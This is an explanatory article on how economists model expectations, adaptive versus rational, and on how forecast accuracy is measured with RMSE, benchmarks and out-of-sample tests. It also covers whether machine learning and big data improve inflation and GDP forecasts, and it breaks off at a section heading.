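# Rational and adaptive expectations, and whether big data and machine learning improve economic forecasts

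## Expectations, forecast errors and how accuracy is measured

In economics, an expectation is a forecast that someone acts on, such as a household's guess about next year's prices or a firm's guess about its sales. Economists have two classic accounts of how people form these forecasts. Under adaptive expectations, people correct their last forecast by part of its error. Under rational expectations, they use all available information and make no errors that anyone could have predicted from it. More recently, researchers have tested whether machine learning (statistical methods that fit flexible patterns to large data sets) can forecast the economy better than people or simple equations, and whether sources such as news text and satellite images improve forecasts.

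A firm and a union signing a one-year contract for a 3 percent raise early in 2026 could not have known how much the raise would be worth, because that depended on inflation over the year. Professional economists were predicting 2.6 percent inflation, so the workers seemed set to gain about 0.4 percent in purchasing power. Three months later the economists had raised their prediction to 3.5 percent, which would leave the workers with a loss of about half a percent, according to the *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) from the Philadelphia Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. The first prediction was made before US and Israeli strikes on Iran sent energy prices surging, as the mortgage magazine MPA reported in *Inflation forecast nearly doubles to 6%, raising pressure on mortgage rates* (2026). Whether such a big error reflects bad forecasting depends on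 whether anything the two sides could have known when they signed pointed to higher inflation.

Economists can find out what people expect today by asking them, but they need a theory of how people forecast to predict what they would expect in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Suppose a central bank wants to know what would happen to wages if it let inflation run at 4 percent for three years. The answer depends on how quickly firms and unions would come to expect 4 percent.

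### Who gets asked

Four US surveys supply much of the evidence. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) began in 1968 and is the country's oldest quarterly survey of macroeconomic forecasts, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page. The bank has run it since 1990. Blue Chip Economic Indicators has polled business economists monthly since 1976 and now covers more than 50 analysts at manufacturers, banks, insurers and brokerages, according to Wolters Kluwer's *U.S. Economy Forecast* (2026). The University of Michigan has surveyed consumers since 1946 and now conducts 900 to 1,000 web interviews a month, according to its *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024). The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE) has published trends going back to June 2013, according to the bank's *Just Released* (2016).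 About 1,300 household heads take part, each for up to twelve months, according to the bank's *Survey of Consumer Expectations* page.

Economists usually work with the mean or median survey answer, which they call the consensus forecast. The consensus forecasts of households and professionals can differ widely. In October 2026 the median household in the SCE expected inflation of 3.9 percent over the next year, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026). The median forecast for inflation over 2027 in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) was 2.3 percent, which is 1.6 points lower.

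In *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1992), the economist Victor Zarnowitz treated professional forecasters' predictions as expectations. He thought the line between professionals, who study the economy, and households and firms, who act in it, was very blurred, because forecasters sell their predictions to companies and governments and their reputations depend on the results.

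### What a forecaster could have known

A forecast's horizon is the time between the date it is made and the period it predicts. Its information set is everything the forecaster could have known when making the forecast.

The Philadelphia Fed sends out the questionnaire for its Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) just after the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output), and panelists reply before the government first revises that estimate (Tom Stark, *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, 2010). In the first-quarter survey, they can see January's interest rates and unemployment rate, but generally not January's consumer prices. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about unemployment and the three-month Treasury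 bill rate (what the US government pays on short loans) matters most when professionals update their short-term forecasts.

Forecasters in the same survey can start from different historical data. A federal shutdown left the October 2025 consumer price data incomplete, so the Philadelphia Fed gave its panelists interpolated values, but some used their own values instead. Zarnowitz distinguished the information that exists in the economy as a whole from the information that one forecaster has, and remarked that outsiders usually can't tell what information a forecaster has. Forecasters themselves probably couldn't list all of it.

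### Errors, bias and RMSE

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. (The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* follow the same convention. Zarnowitz subtracts the other way round, which flips every sign.) For T forecasts with errors e₁ to e_T:

- Bias = (e₁ + … + e_T) / T, the average error.
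- Mean squared error (MSE) = (e₁² + … + e_T²) / T.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) = √MSE, which is back in the units of the forecast, e.g. percentage points.

The table gives an invented example covering four years of inflation. It shows a forecast made at the start of each year beside the forecast from a very simple rule, "same as last year". Inflation was 2 percent in the year before the table starts.

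| Year | Outcome | Forecast | Error | "Same as last year" | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | −2 |

The forecaster's errors add up to 1, so the bias is 0.25 points. The squared errors are 1, 1, 0 and 1, which gives an MSE of 0.75 and an RMSE of about 0.87. The lazy rule has a bias of exactly zero, because its misses cancel. But its squared errors are 1, 4, 1 and 4, so its MSE is 2.5 and its RMSE about 1.58. A forecast can be unbiased and still bad. (In general, MSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. The lazy rule has no bias and a lot of variance.)

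Squaring errors also makes a 2-point miss count four times as much as a 1-point miss, and makes misses in either direction count the same. Those weights don't suit many real decisions. A union that minds a real pay cut more than it values an equal gain has a reason to plan on inflation above its average guess. Zarnowitz argued more generally that if errors in one direction hurt forecasters more, a biased forecast may be the best one for them. Mean squared error (MSE) is still the usual measure of accuracy.

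### Compared with what?

Whether an RMSE of 0.87 is good depends on how much inflation moves. If inflation barely moves, it's very poor. Economists therefore compare a forecast with a benchmark, which is a forecast of the same target made by a standard method. The relative RMSE is the forecast's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, and a value below 1 means that the forecast is more accurate than the benchmark. One benchmark is the no-change forecast, which predicts that inflation will be the same as last year. The forecaster in the table has a relative RMSE of 0.87/1.58, or about 0.55, against this benchmark.

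The no-change forecast is easy to beat when a variable tends to return to its average. An autoregression (AR) allows for this by predicting a variable from its own past values, in the simplest case as a + b × last year's value, with a and b estimated from earlier data. Suppose earlier data gave a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so that half of any gap from 3 percent persists into the next year. The AR forecasts for the four years are then 2.5, 3, 4 and 3.5, with an RMSE of about 1.27. With the AR as the benchmark instead of the no-change forecast, the forecaster's relative RMSE rises from 0.55 to 0.68, even though the forecaster's predictions are the same. A survey consensus is a third benchmark and is often harder to beat, because respondents can run an autoregression and add whatever else they know.

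Stark ran these comparisons for the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1985 to 2007. For GDP growth in the current quarter, measured against the first official figures, the consensus forecast's root mean squared error was 0.68 times that of a no-change forecast and 0.81 times that of an autoregression, which uses only past growth. For growth four quarters later, the ratios were 0.74 and 0.98, so the consensus was hardly better than the autoregression. For the ten-year Treasury rate a year out, the consensus did no better than the no-change forecast.

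His unemployment result is the one I'd call most instructive for what follows, if only because it is so easy to get wrong.

The consensus forecast of the current quarter's unemployment rate had an RMSE 0.60 times that of an autoregression (AR) built on quarterly averages. But the panelists had already seen the first month's unemployment rate, which the AR did not include. When Stark added the monthly figures to the AR, the ratio rose to 0.85, so much of the panel's apparent skill came from having more recent data. A fair benchmark should use the same information as the forecast.

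RMSE also gives a rough margin of error. If errors average zero and follow a bell curve, about two outcomes in three fall within one RMSE of the forecast. Stark's RMSE for growth four quarters ahead was 1.78 points. In 2026, the SPF forecast 2.2 percent growth for the third quarter of 2027. If errors are still about as large as they were before 2008, growth that quarter has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 0.4 and 4.0 percent.

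### Hindsight

In the table, the forecasts were too low by 0.25 points on average. Adding 0.25 to every forecast would have cut the MSE from 0.75 to 0.69. This is an in-sample fit, because the correction comes from the same four years it is tested on.

Nobody could have made that correction at the time, though. The forecaster could instead have added the average of the errors so far, which was nothing in year 1, 1 point in year 2, 1 point in year 3 and 0.67 points in year 4. The errors would then have been +1, 0, −1 and −1.67, and the MSE would have risen to 1.19. This second exercise is an out-of-sample test, in which the numbers in a rule come only from periods before the one used to judge it.

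Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, applied this standard to published claims that people's forecast errors are predictable. They took the idea from finance, where variables that seemed to predict stock returns in hindsight had mostly failed out of sample. They estimated each model on at least 40 periods of data before its first prediction, then re-estimated it as each new period arrived. Many of the published patterns failed, and using them to correct forecasts would have increased the errors.

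An out-of-sample test discards data, so it is less likely than an in-sample fit to detect a pattern that is genuine and stable. Eva and Winkler concede this objection but reply that researchers rarely have grounds to be so confident that a model is stable. Their reply seems right for anyone who wants to forecast better, because a bias that changes size every few years is hard to correct, even if it was real each time.

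### The outcome moves too

The government revises many of its figures after publishing them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). On November 25 it raised that to 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), mainly because of higher investment and consumer spending. The SPF consensus during the quarter had been 2.5 percent, so its error was 0.9 percentage points measured against the first figure and 1.8 against the second.

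Revisions to official data can change how accurate forecasts appear. Stark scored the same current-quarter GDP forecasts against successive versions of the data, and their RMSE rose from 1.40 percentage points against the first release to 1.92 against the figures available in 2010. The ratio of the panel's RMSE to that of the AR model also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91, which is close enough to 1 that the panel's remaining advantage could be due to chance. Researchers therefore have to choose which version of the data to use. Zarnowitz used late figures, and noted that this makes forecasters responsible for predicting the revisions. Eva and Winkler used the first available figures.

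Revisions cause worse problems in a model's inputs. If a researcher tests a model on today's revised data, the model uses numbers that the BEA published long after the supposed forecast date. Researchers can avoid this by using real-time data, the figures as they stood at the time, which the Philadelphia Fed stores as dated snapshots. An out-of-sample test on real-time data is much stricter than checking how well a model fits revised data, because it excludes both later periods and later corrections to earlier ones.

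Official figures also arrive late, which creates demand for nowcasts, estimates of the current or just-ended period made before the official number comes out. A well-known example is the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), a model that recalculates GDP growth after each major data release, with no human adjustment. Its first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026, on October 29, was 3.2 percent. By November 25 it was 2.9 percent. The economist Menzie Chinn, in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026), compared this with the third quarter's 4.3 percent and took it as a sign of slowing. The estimate rose to 3.1 percent on December 1, after reports on manufacturing and construction, and fell to 1.8 percent three days later, after the jobs report.

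### Three things called "big data"

People use "big data" for at least three things, and they help (or fail to help) a forecast in different ways.

Big data sometimes means using hundreds of official series as variables instead of a handful. This risks overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns that don't recur. With 60 quarters of history and 60 unrelated variables, an ordinary regression can generally fit the past perfectly yet be useless for forecasting.

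More data sometimes means more observations per period, such as daily card payments instead of a monthly retail figure, or millions of individual prices instead of one index. These can make a nowcast considerably more accurate, but they don't add to the number of past recessions from which a model can learn. Even the long-running Survey of Professional Forecasters covers only about 230 quarters.

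Sometimes big data also means new kinds of sources, such as news articles or satellite images. Someone has to turn these into numbers before a model can use them, and hindsight can influence the choice of method here too.

### Why a machine can test a theory about people

Suppose people's forecast f really is the true average of the outcome y given their information set. Let m be any other forecast that uses only that same information. Then

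average of (y − m)² = average of (y − f)² + average of (f − m)².

The cross term drops out because f − m depends only on what people already knew, which can't predict their error y − f. The last term can't be negative. So no machine restricted to the same information can have a lower MSE than rational forecasters, except by luck in a short sample. If a machine reliably has a lower MSE, out of sample and on real-time data, that is evidence that people didn't use all the information they had.

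*Bias Tracker*, a data page on the economist Sydney Ludvigson's website, puts this into practice. It defines the bias in the SPF's median forecasts of inflation and GDP growth as the survey forecast minus a machine forecast made at the same date, without using the eventual outcome at all. (This is a different quantity from the average error above, and here a positive number means that people forecast higher than the machine did.)

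When a machine forecasts better than people, this is evidence against their rationality only if both had the same information. If the machine fails to beat them, that doesn't show they are rational, because it may just be a poor machine. If it wins because its training data included later events, a problem known as data leakage, the result shows nothing about people. And if it wins by using satellite images that no panelist had seen, it may be very useful, but the panelists could still have been perfectly rational.

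## Adaptive expectations and how they correct past errors

A firm that expected 2 percent inflation and got 6 has made a forecast error of 4 percentage points. Under adaptive expectations, it raises its next forecast by a fixed share of that error. This share, called the adjustment weight or γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.5, the firm now expects 4 percent inflation.

Write yₜ for the outcome in year t and fₜ for the forecast of it. The rule is then

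fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + γ(yₜ − fₜ) = γyₜ + (1 − γ)fₜ.

The new forecast is γ times the latest outcome plus 1 − γ times the previous forecast. If γ = 1, the new forecast equals the latest outcome, which is the no-change forecast. If γ = 0, the forecast never changes.

The previous forecast came from the same rule a year earlier, so fₜ = γyₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)fₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the formula gives

fₜ₊₁ = γyₜ + γ(1 − γ)yₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)²fₜ₋₁.

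The same substitution works for fₜ₋₁, and for every forecast before it, and the end result is

fₜ₊₁ = γyₜ + γ(1 − γ)yₜ₋₁ + γ(1 − γ)²yₜ₋₂ + γ(1 − γ)³yₜ₋₃ + …

An adaptive forecast is therefore a weighted average of all past outcomes. The weights add up to 1 and shrink by the same proportion with each year of age. With γ = 0.5 they are 50 percent, 25 percent, 12.5 percent and so on, and the last four years carry about 94 percent of the total. (Some printed versions of this formula shift the dates by a period. The newest outcome that the forecaster has seen should get the weight γ.)

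### Cagan, Friedman and Nerlove

*Empirical Tests of the Formation of Expectations*, a survey by Svendsen (1993) for Statistics Norway, traces adaptive expectations to Irving Fisher's work in the 1920s. Adaptive expectations became a standard tool in the 1950s, when economists wanted to include expectations in their equations but had hardly any measurements of them.

Phillip Cagan (1956) studied seven hyperinflations, including Germany's in the early 1920s. Cash loses value as prices rise, so people hold less of it when they expect high inflation, and Cagan wanted to know how much less. He had data on money and prices but not on expectations, so he assumed that people forecast adaptively and looked for the speed of adjustment that best explained how much money they held. His estimates imply that people corrected between about 5 and 30 percent of their error each month, depending on the country.

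Milton Friedman (1957) applied the rule to incomes. He argued that households base their spending on permanent income, roughly what they regard as normal, rather than on a single year's income. Permanent income can't be observed either, so Friedman estimated it from current and past incomes with adaptive weights. He fitted the result to US consumption from 1905 to 1951, excluding the war years. The best fit gave 33 percent of the weight to the current year's income and 22 percent to the year before. This adjustment is much slower than in Cagan's hyperinflations. Friedman took the difference as support for both studies, since people ought to adjust faster when conditions change faster.

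From 1933 to 1937, during the Great Depression, households spent more than Friedman's equation predicted. He thought people recognized the Depression as exceptional, and so lowered their idea of a normal income less than the equation implied.

Marc Nerlove applied the rule to farmers, who have to plant before they know what the crop will sell for. He looked back on the model in a lecture two decades later (Nerlove, 1979, *The Dynamics of Supply*). Farmers in the model have an expected "normal" price, which they revise each year by a share of the gap between the latest price and what they had expected. The normal price determines the area they would like to plant, but they move only part of the way from last year's area to the desired one. Farmers may therefore respond slowly to prices because they are slow to revise their expectations or because they are slow to adjust the area they plant.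 These two causes are hard to tell apart using data on planted area.

Even so, the model was widely used. A survey from the 1970s listed more than 600 estimates of how farm supply responds to prices, and Nerlove reported that most of the studies used his basic model. He was not very happy about this, and called the rule ad hoc because he had assumed it instead of deriving it from what a farmer would do to earn the most.

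Slow correction can also steady a market. Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, applied the rule to the cobweb, a cycle in which a high price leads farmers to plant too much, the glut pushes the price down, and they then plant too little. Suppose farmers expect a price $1 above its long-run level and grow enough to push the actual price $1.50 below that level. If they then expect last year's price (γ = 1), their next forecast will be $1.50 too low, the price will end up $2.25 too high, and the swings will keep growing. With γ = 0.5, their next forecast is 0.5 × (−1.50) + 0.5 × 1, or 25 cents too low. The price then ends up only 37.5 cents too high, and the cycle soon dies out.

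### A jump and a climb

How well the rule works depends on how the outcome moves. The table shows two cases for a forecaster with γ = 0.5 who starts out expecting 2 percent inflation. Inflation jumps to 6 percent and stays there in one case, and rises by one percentage point every year in the other.

| Year | Inflation after a jump | Forecast | Error | Inflation in a steady climb | Forecast | Error |
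| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.125 | 1.875 |

After the jump, the error halves every year. In the steady climb it grows towards 2 points and stays there.

Both results follow from one equation. If e is the forecast error, then

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)eₜ + (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ).

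The new error is the part of the old error that the forecaster left uncorrected, plus the latest change in inflation. After a jump, inflation stops changing, so the error shrinks each year. In the climb, each year's rise in inflation adds another point to the error. The error stops growing when the forecaster corrects exactly one point a year, which happens when γe = 1, or e = 1/γ. With γ = 0.5, that is 2 points. A higher γ reduces the error but can't eliminate it, and even the no-change forecast (γ = 1) is always one point too low.

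Critics of the rule had the steady climb in mind. As Svendsen puts the objection, people who forecast this way underestimate inflation for as long as it is rising and overestimate it while it falls. A union that made this error would sign contracts that left its members 2 percent worse off than they expected every year, when it could have fixed the problem by adding 2 points to each forecast. It is hard to believe that nobody would notice. The rule also ignores everything except the variable's own past. Under this rule, a union that read in the newspaper that the government was about to double fuel taxes would not change its forecast until prices had gone up.

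Real incomes had grown by about 2 percent a year, so an average of past incomes would always have been too low. Friedman knew this and built 2 percent annual growth into his formula. This correction works if the trend is steady and the forecaster knows it, but inflation has no such dependable trend.

The errors after the jump are less clearly mistakes. Nobody could have foreseen the first error, which was 4 points. People could have avoided the later errors, of 2 points or less, only if they could tell that inflation would stay at 6 percent. If inflation had fallen back to 2 percent in the second year, the adaptive forecast of 4 percent would have been 2 points too high, and a no-change forecast of 6 percent would have been 4 points too high.

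### When the rule is the best possible forecast

In 1960, John Muth worked out when forecasters should correct for only part of a past error. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* describes how he started from Friedman's rule and looked for the forecasting problem it would solve optimally.

The answer is a series with two parts, which forecasters never see separately. One part is a random walk, a trend that moves by a random step each period and has no tendency to come back. The other is noise that lasts for a single period. If xₜ is the trend, wₜ its latest step and vₜ the noise, then

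yₜ = xₜ + vₜ, and xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ.

Someone who sees inflation come in 4 points higher than they expected doesn't know how much of the surprise is a lasting change in trend and how much is temporary noise. The best correction to their next forecast depends on how large each part usually is.

Let Q be the variance of the trend's steps, R the variance of the noise, and q = Q/R. Let P be the variance of the forecaster's error about the trend, xₜ − fₜ, once the rule has run long enough for that variance to settle.

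1. The forecaster sees the total error yₜ − fₜ and corrects a share γ of it. The error about the trend that remains has variance (1 − γ)²P + γ²R. This is smallest when γ = P/(P + R), and it then equals (1 − γ)P.
2. Before the next outcome the trend takes another step, which adds Q. Since P has settled down, (1 − γ)P + Q = P, so γP = Q.
3. The formula for γ in step 1 can be rearranged as P = γR/(1 − γ). Putting this into γP = Q and dividing by R gives γ²/(1 − γ) = q, or γ² + qγ − q = 0.

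The positive solution is

γ = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2.

For q = 0.5, the square root is √2.25 = 1.5, so γ = (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The forecaster in the table therefore does as well as anyone could if the noise has twice the variance of the trend's steps. If the steps are large compared with the noise, most surprises last and γ should be close to 1. For example, the best γ is 0.83 when q = 4. If the steps are small, most surprises fade, and the best γ is about 0.1 when q = 0.01.

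For a series of this kind, adaptive and rational expectations give the same forecast if people know only past outcomes and use the right γ. Economists writing on VoxEU call such forecasts "rationally adaptive". The same forecast is also the best one for every later period, because the trend is as likely to go up as down and nobody can predict the noise.

Muth's result makes it harder to show that people forecast badly. If inflation follows a random walk, it can rise five years in a row by chance. An adaptive forecaster will probably guess too low in most of those years, and the errors will look systematic afterwards, even though nothing in past inflation would have predicted them. The objection about the steady climb holds only if people could have known that the climb would continue.

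### Last year's inflation as a forecast

If the rule is sensible for US inflation, forecasts based only on past inflation should be hard to beat. In the 1990s, many economists thought such forecasts were easy to beat using the Phillips curve, which says that inflation tends to rise when unemployment is below the NAIRU, the rate at which inflation holds steady. According to the Minneapolis Fed, share prices regularly plunged on news of falling unemployment because analysts expected the central bank to raise interest rates.

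Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared Phillips curve forecasts with a simple forecast that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the last. Over 15 years, the simple forecast was at least as accurate as every Phillips curve forecast they tested, including the Federal Reserve's own. These Phillips curve forecasts were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would go up or down. The San Francisco Fed's FRBSF Economic Letter (2002) pointed out that the simple forecast assumes today's unemployment rate carries no useful information about future inflation.

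In quarterly data, using last year's inflation as a forecast gives each of the last four quarters a 25 percent weight and ignores everything earlier, so it isn't quite an adaptive forecast. It also came with no explanation of why it worked or when it might stop working.

### A weight that changes

Stock and Watson (2007) offered an explanation in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* They modeled inflation as Muth's trend plus noise, but let the sizes of both change over time. Their model therefore amounts to an adaptive rule whose γ varies.

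They estimated that from 1960 to 1983 the trend's quarterly steps had a standard deviation of 0.914 percentage points and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.662. The ratio of the variances is q = (0.914/0.662)² = 1.91, and Muth's formula gives γ = 0.72. From 1984 to 2004 the standard deviation of the noise was similar, at 0.610 points, but that of the steps fell to 0.259, which gives q = 0.18 and γ = 0.34. By the end of 2004 their estimate of γ had fallen to about 0.15. The best adaptive forecaster would therefore have corrected about 72% of each quarter's error in the 1970s, but only about 15% at the end of 2004.

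Stock and Watson didn't settle why the trend became steadier. Better monetary policy was the obvious explanation, they wrote, but they added that obvious explanations aren't always right. If policy was the cause, then nobody can treat γ as a fixed habit when predicting the effects of a new policy, which is the heart of an objection that Robert Lucas made in 1976. (Even so, Liao, in *Adaptive expectations and reaction to information*, has recently revived the rule with a γ that doesn't depend on how the economy behaves.)

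The next table shows how accurately several rules would have forecast inflation in the GDP price index over the following four quarters. The top row gives the RMSE of an autoregression in percentage points. The other rows give each rule's RMSE relative to that of the autoregression, calculated here from the ratios of mean squared errors that Stock and Watson report.

| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
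| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregression (RMSE, points) | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Last year's inflation | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Adaptive rule, γ = 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Adaptive rule, γ = 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Adaptive rule, γ re-estimated on the last ten years | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Every method became much more accurate after 1984 because inflation was calmer. The Phillips curve's forecasts were better than the autoregression's before then, but much worse than the autoregression's afterward. An adaptive rule that adjusted quickly was best in the turbulent period, while one that adjusted slowly did better in the calm period, as Muth's formula implies.

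The table also shows why Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast, a plain average of the last four quarters, did so well in the years they studied. With γ = 0.35, an adaptive rule gives those quarters weights of 35, 23, 15 and 10 percent, which isn't far from 25 percent each. In the 1970s, the best rule put about 75 percent of the weight on the latest quarter, and the four-quarter average reacted too slowly. Even after 1984, the average is a poor forecast of the next quarter alone, with an RMSE about 10 percent above the autoregression's.

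The differences between the better rules are small compared with the uncertainty about them. After 1984, the rule that uses last year's inflation has a mean squared error ratio of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.18, so its lead over the autoregression could easily be luck. Stock and Watson chose the two fixed values of γ after seeing both periods, which gives those rules the benefit of hindsight. The rule in the last row allows a fairer comparison because it estimates γ only from earlier quarters, though from revised data. It has a lower mean squared error than the autoregression in both periods.

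The study's most convincing out-of-sample result is for a model that Charles Nelson and William Schwert published in 1977. The model is closely related to the adaptive rule and uses weights they estimated on data from 1953 to 1971. It forecast badly in the late 1970s, but after 1984, with the same weights, it was among the most accurate models at every horizon. Stock and Watson explain that the trend had become about as steady as it was in the 1950s and 1960s, so the old weights were right again. They thought it unwise to rely on any fixed weights, since inflation's behavior could change again.

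### The surge of 2021 to 2023

Inflation did so after the pandemic. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, tested several of these rules on US consumer prices, using the data up to each month from December 2020 to November 2023. The study is mainly about a neural network for estimating the trend, with the older rules as benchmarks. The table covers twelve forecasts of average inflation over the following twelve months, timed to match the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF).

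| Forecast | Average error, early 2021 to mid-2022 | Average error, mid-2022 to late 2023 | RMSE, all twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's inflation | 1.66 | −2.46 | 3.25 |
| Stock and Watson's model | 1.19 | −1.93 | 2.68 |
| Autoregression on twelve months | 1.46 | −1.33 | 2.12 |
| SPF median | 3.91 | −0.24 | 3.05 |

Forecasts based on last year's inflation lagged behind actual inflation, as the adaptive forecasts did in the steady climb. They were too low while inflation rose and too high while it fell. Stock and Watson's model had a milder form of the same problem. Letting γ change helped, but inflation was still the model's only input for estimating whether the surge would last. Estimated on the data available in March 2022, the model put trend inflation at 10.7 percent. Estimated again on data up to the end of 2025, it puts the peak of the trend at 7.3 percent and treats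 much of the inflation that had looked permanent in early 2022 as noise.

The ordinary autoregression, in which inflation drifts back towards its average, was the most accurate of the four. But that ranking may well not hold in the next surge, because the comparison uses twelve overlapping forecasts of a single surge, made with revised data.

The professional forecasters did worse than each of these rules while inflation was rising. In the first quarter of 2021 they expected inflation of 2.2 percent over the coming year, and it turned out to be 7.3 percent. Once inflation started to fall, they did far better than the rules, with an RMSE of 0.51 percentage points against 1.69 for the autoregression and 3.02 for last year's inflation. In the summer of 2022, past inflation gave little reason to expect such a fast decline. The forecasters could also take into account that the Federal Reserve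 was raising interest rates quickly and had promised to return inflation to 2 percent, which probably helped them predict the decline.

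## Rational expectations and how they respond to policy

A year after working out when the adaptive rule is the best one, John Muth proposed in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961) that firms' expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". This theory has no fixed rule for how firms form expectations.

If Iₜ is the information set in period t, the rational forecast of the next outcome is

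fₜ₊₁ = E[yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ],

which is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is given that information. If a crop has a one-in-four chance of selling for $60 and otherwise sells for $40, the rational forecast is $45, a price that will never occur.

Muth's main argument was that if economists could predict prices much better than firms, they could profit by speculating in the goods, running a firm or selling their forecasts, but only until firms' expectations caught up. He meant this as a description of firms, not as advice to them.

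He did not claim that firms forecast accurately, that they agree with each other, or that their calculations resemble an economist's equations. Individual firms can be badly wrong, as long as their mistakes are mostly unrelated and cancel out in the average. If the weather is unpredictable enough, the average forecast can have a large RMSE and still be rational.

### Two conditions that data can test

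Given what people knew, the average of the forecast error eₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − fₜ₊₁ is

E[eₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] − fₜ₊₁ = 0.

Two results follow.

1. If the average error is zero whatever people happen to know, it is zero overall: E[eₜ₊₁] = 0. Rational forecasts have no bias.
2. Let z be anything in the information set, such as last year's inflation, the previous error or the forecast itself. Given Iₜ, z is just a known number, so E[z·eₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = z × 0 = 0, and therefore E[z·eₜ₊₁] = 0 overall. Since the average error is also zero, the covariance between z and the error is zero. Nothing that people knew is correlated with their errors.

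The adaptive forecaster in the steady climb fails both tests because the errors settle at 2 points and anyone could predict each error from the one before.

The second condition covers past errors only if people knew them when they made the new forecast. Someone who predicts inflation a year ahead every quarter hasn't yet seen how the last three forecasts turned out, so those errors can be correlated with the next one even if the forecaster is rational.

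The averages are also over everything that could have happened, which may differ from what did happen. Suppose inflation each year has a 10 percent chance of being 12 percent and is otherwise 2 percent. The rational forecast is 3 percent. There is a 35 percent chance that ten years pass without a jump, in which case every error is −1 percentage point and the forecasters look consistently biased.

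A rational forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, so the variance of the outcome equals the variance of the forecast plus the variance of the error. Forecasts should therefore vary less than outcomes. Muth used this to explain why firms in surveys tended to predict smaller changes than actually occurred. Such forecasts can be rational even though they look too cautious.

### Farmers who plant before they know the price

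Muth's example was a market like the one in Nerlove's cobweb, for a crop that farmers can't store. With invented numbers, suppose farmers grow 8 tons for every dollar of price they expect, and the price is $90 minus 10 cents for every ton that reaches the market. Then

price = 90 − 0.8 × expected price − shock,

where the shock is the effect of the weather on the price. It is positive in a good year, averages zero, and nobody can predict it.

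If farmers are rational, the price p they expect equals the average price the equation gives when they expect p. That means p = 90 − 0.8p, so 1.8p = 90 and p = 50.

Suppose that farmers start out expecting 40 and that the weather is normal every year. The table shows what happens under each of three rules they might follow.

| Year | "Same price as last time" | Price | Adaptive, γ = 0.5 | Price | Rational | Price |
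| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 58 | 40 | 58 | 40 | 58 |
| 2 | 58 | 43.6 | 49 | 50.8 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 55.1 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 | 50 |

Farmers who expect last year's price make errors of +18, −14.4, +11.5, −9.2 and +7.4. Each error is 80 percent as large as the one before and has the opposite sign, so anyone who kept records could predict the next one. The adaptive farmers do almost as well as the rational ones.

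Adaptive farmers do worse once the weather varies. If everyone expects a price of 50 and a bumper harvest pushes it down to 41, the rational forecast for the next year is still 50, because the weather will probably be normal again. The adaptive farmers lower their forecast to 45.5, plant too little, and get a price of 53.6.

But if the price fell by 9 because of better seed, which raises every future harvest too, the rational forecast does change. It solves p = 81 − 0.8p, which gives 45. That is a correction of 5 points for an error of 9, so γ = 5/9, or about 0.56. Muth showed that this holds generally. When every shock is permanent, the rational forecast is an adaptive one, with an adjustment weight that depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to the price. In this market the right γ is therefore 0 if shocks last one season and 0.56 if they last forever. (Storage changes the answer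 again. Speculators who hold part of a good harvest for later spread its effect over several years, so last year's price becomes useful for predicting the next one.)

Muth compared this with evidence on farm prices. If farmers expected last year's price, price peaks should come about two production periods apart. Hog cycles were longer, and for other commodities the gap between peaks tended to exceed three periods. Farmers' average price forecasts were also considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, though individual farmers disagreed a lot. Muth warned against relying too heavily on cycle length as evidence, because persistent shocks can lengthen cycles whatever farmers expect.

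### Why an equation can fail when the policy changes

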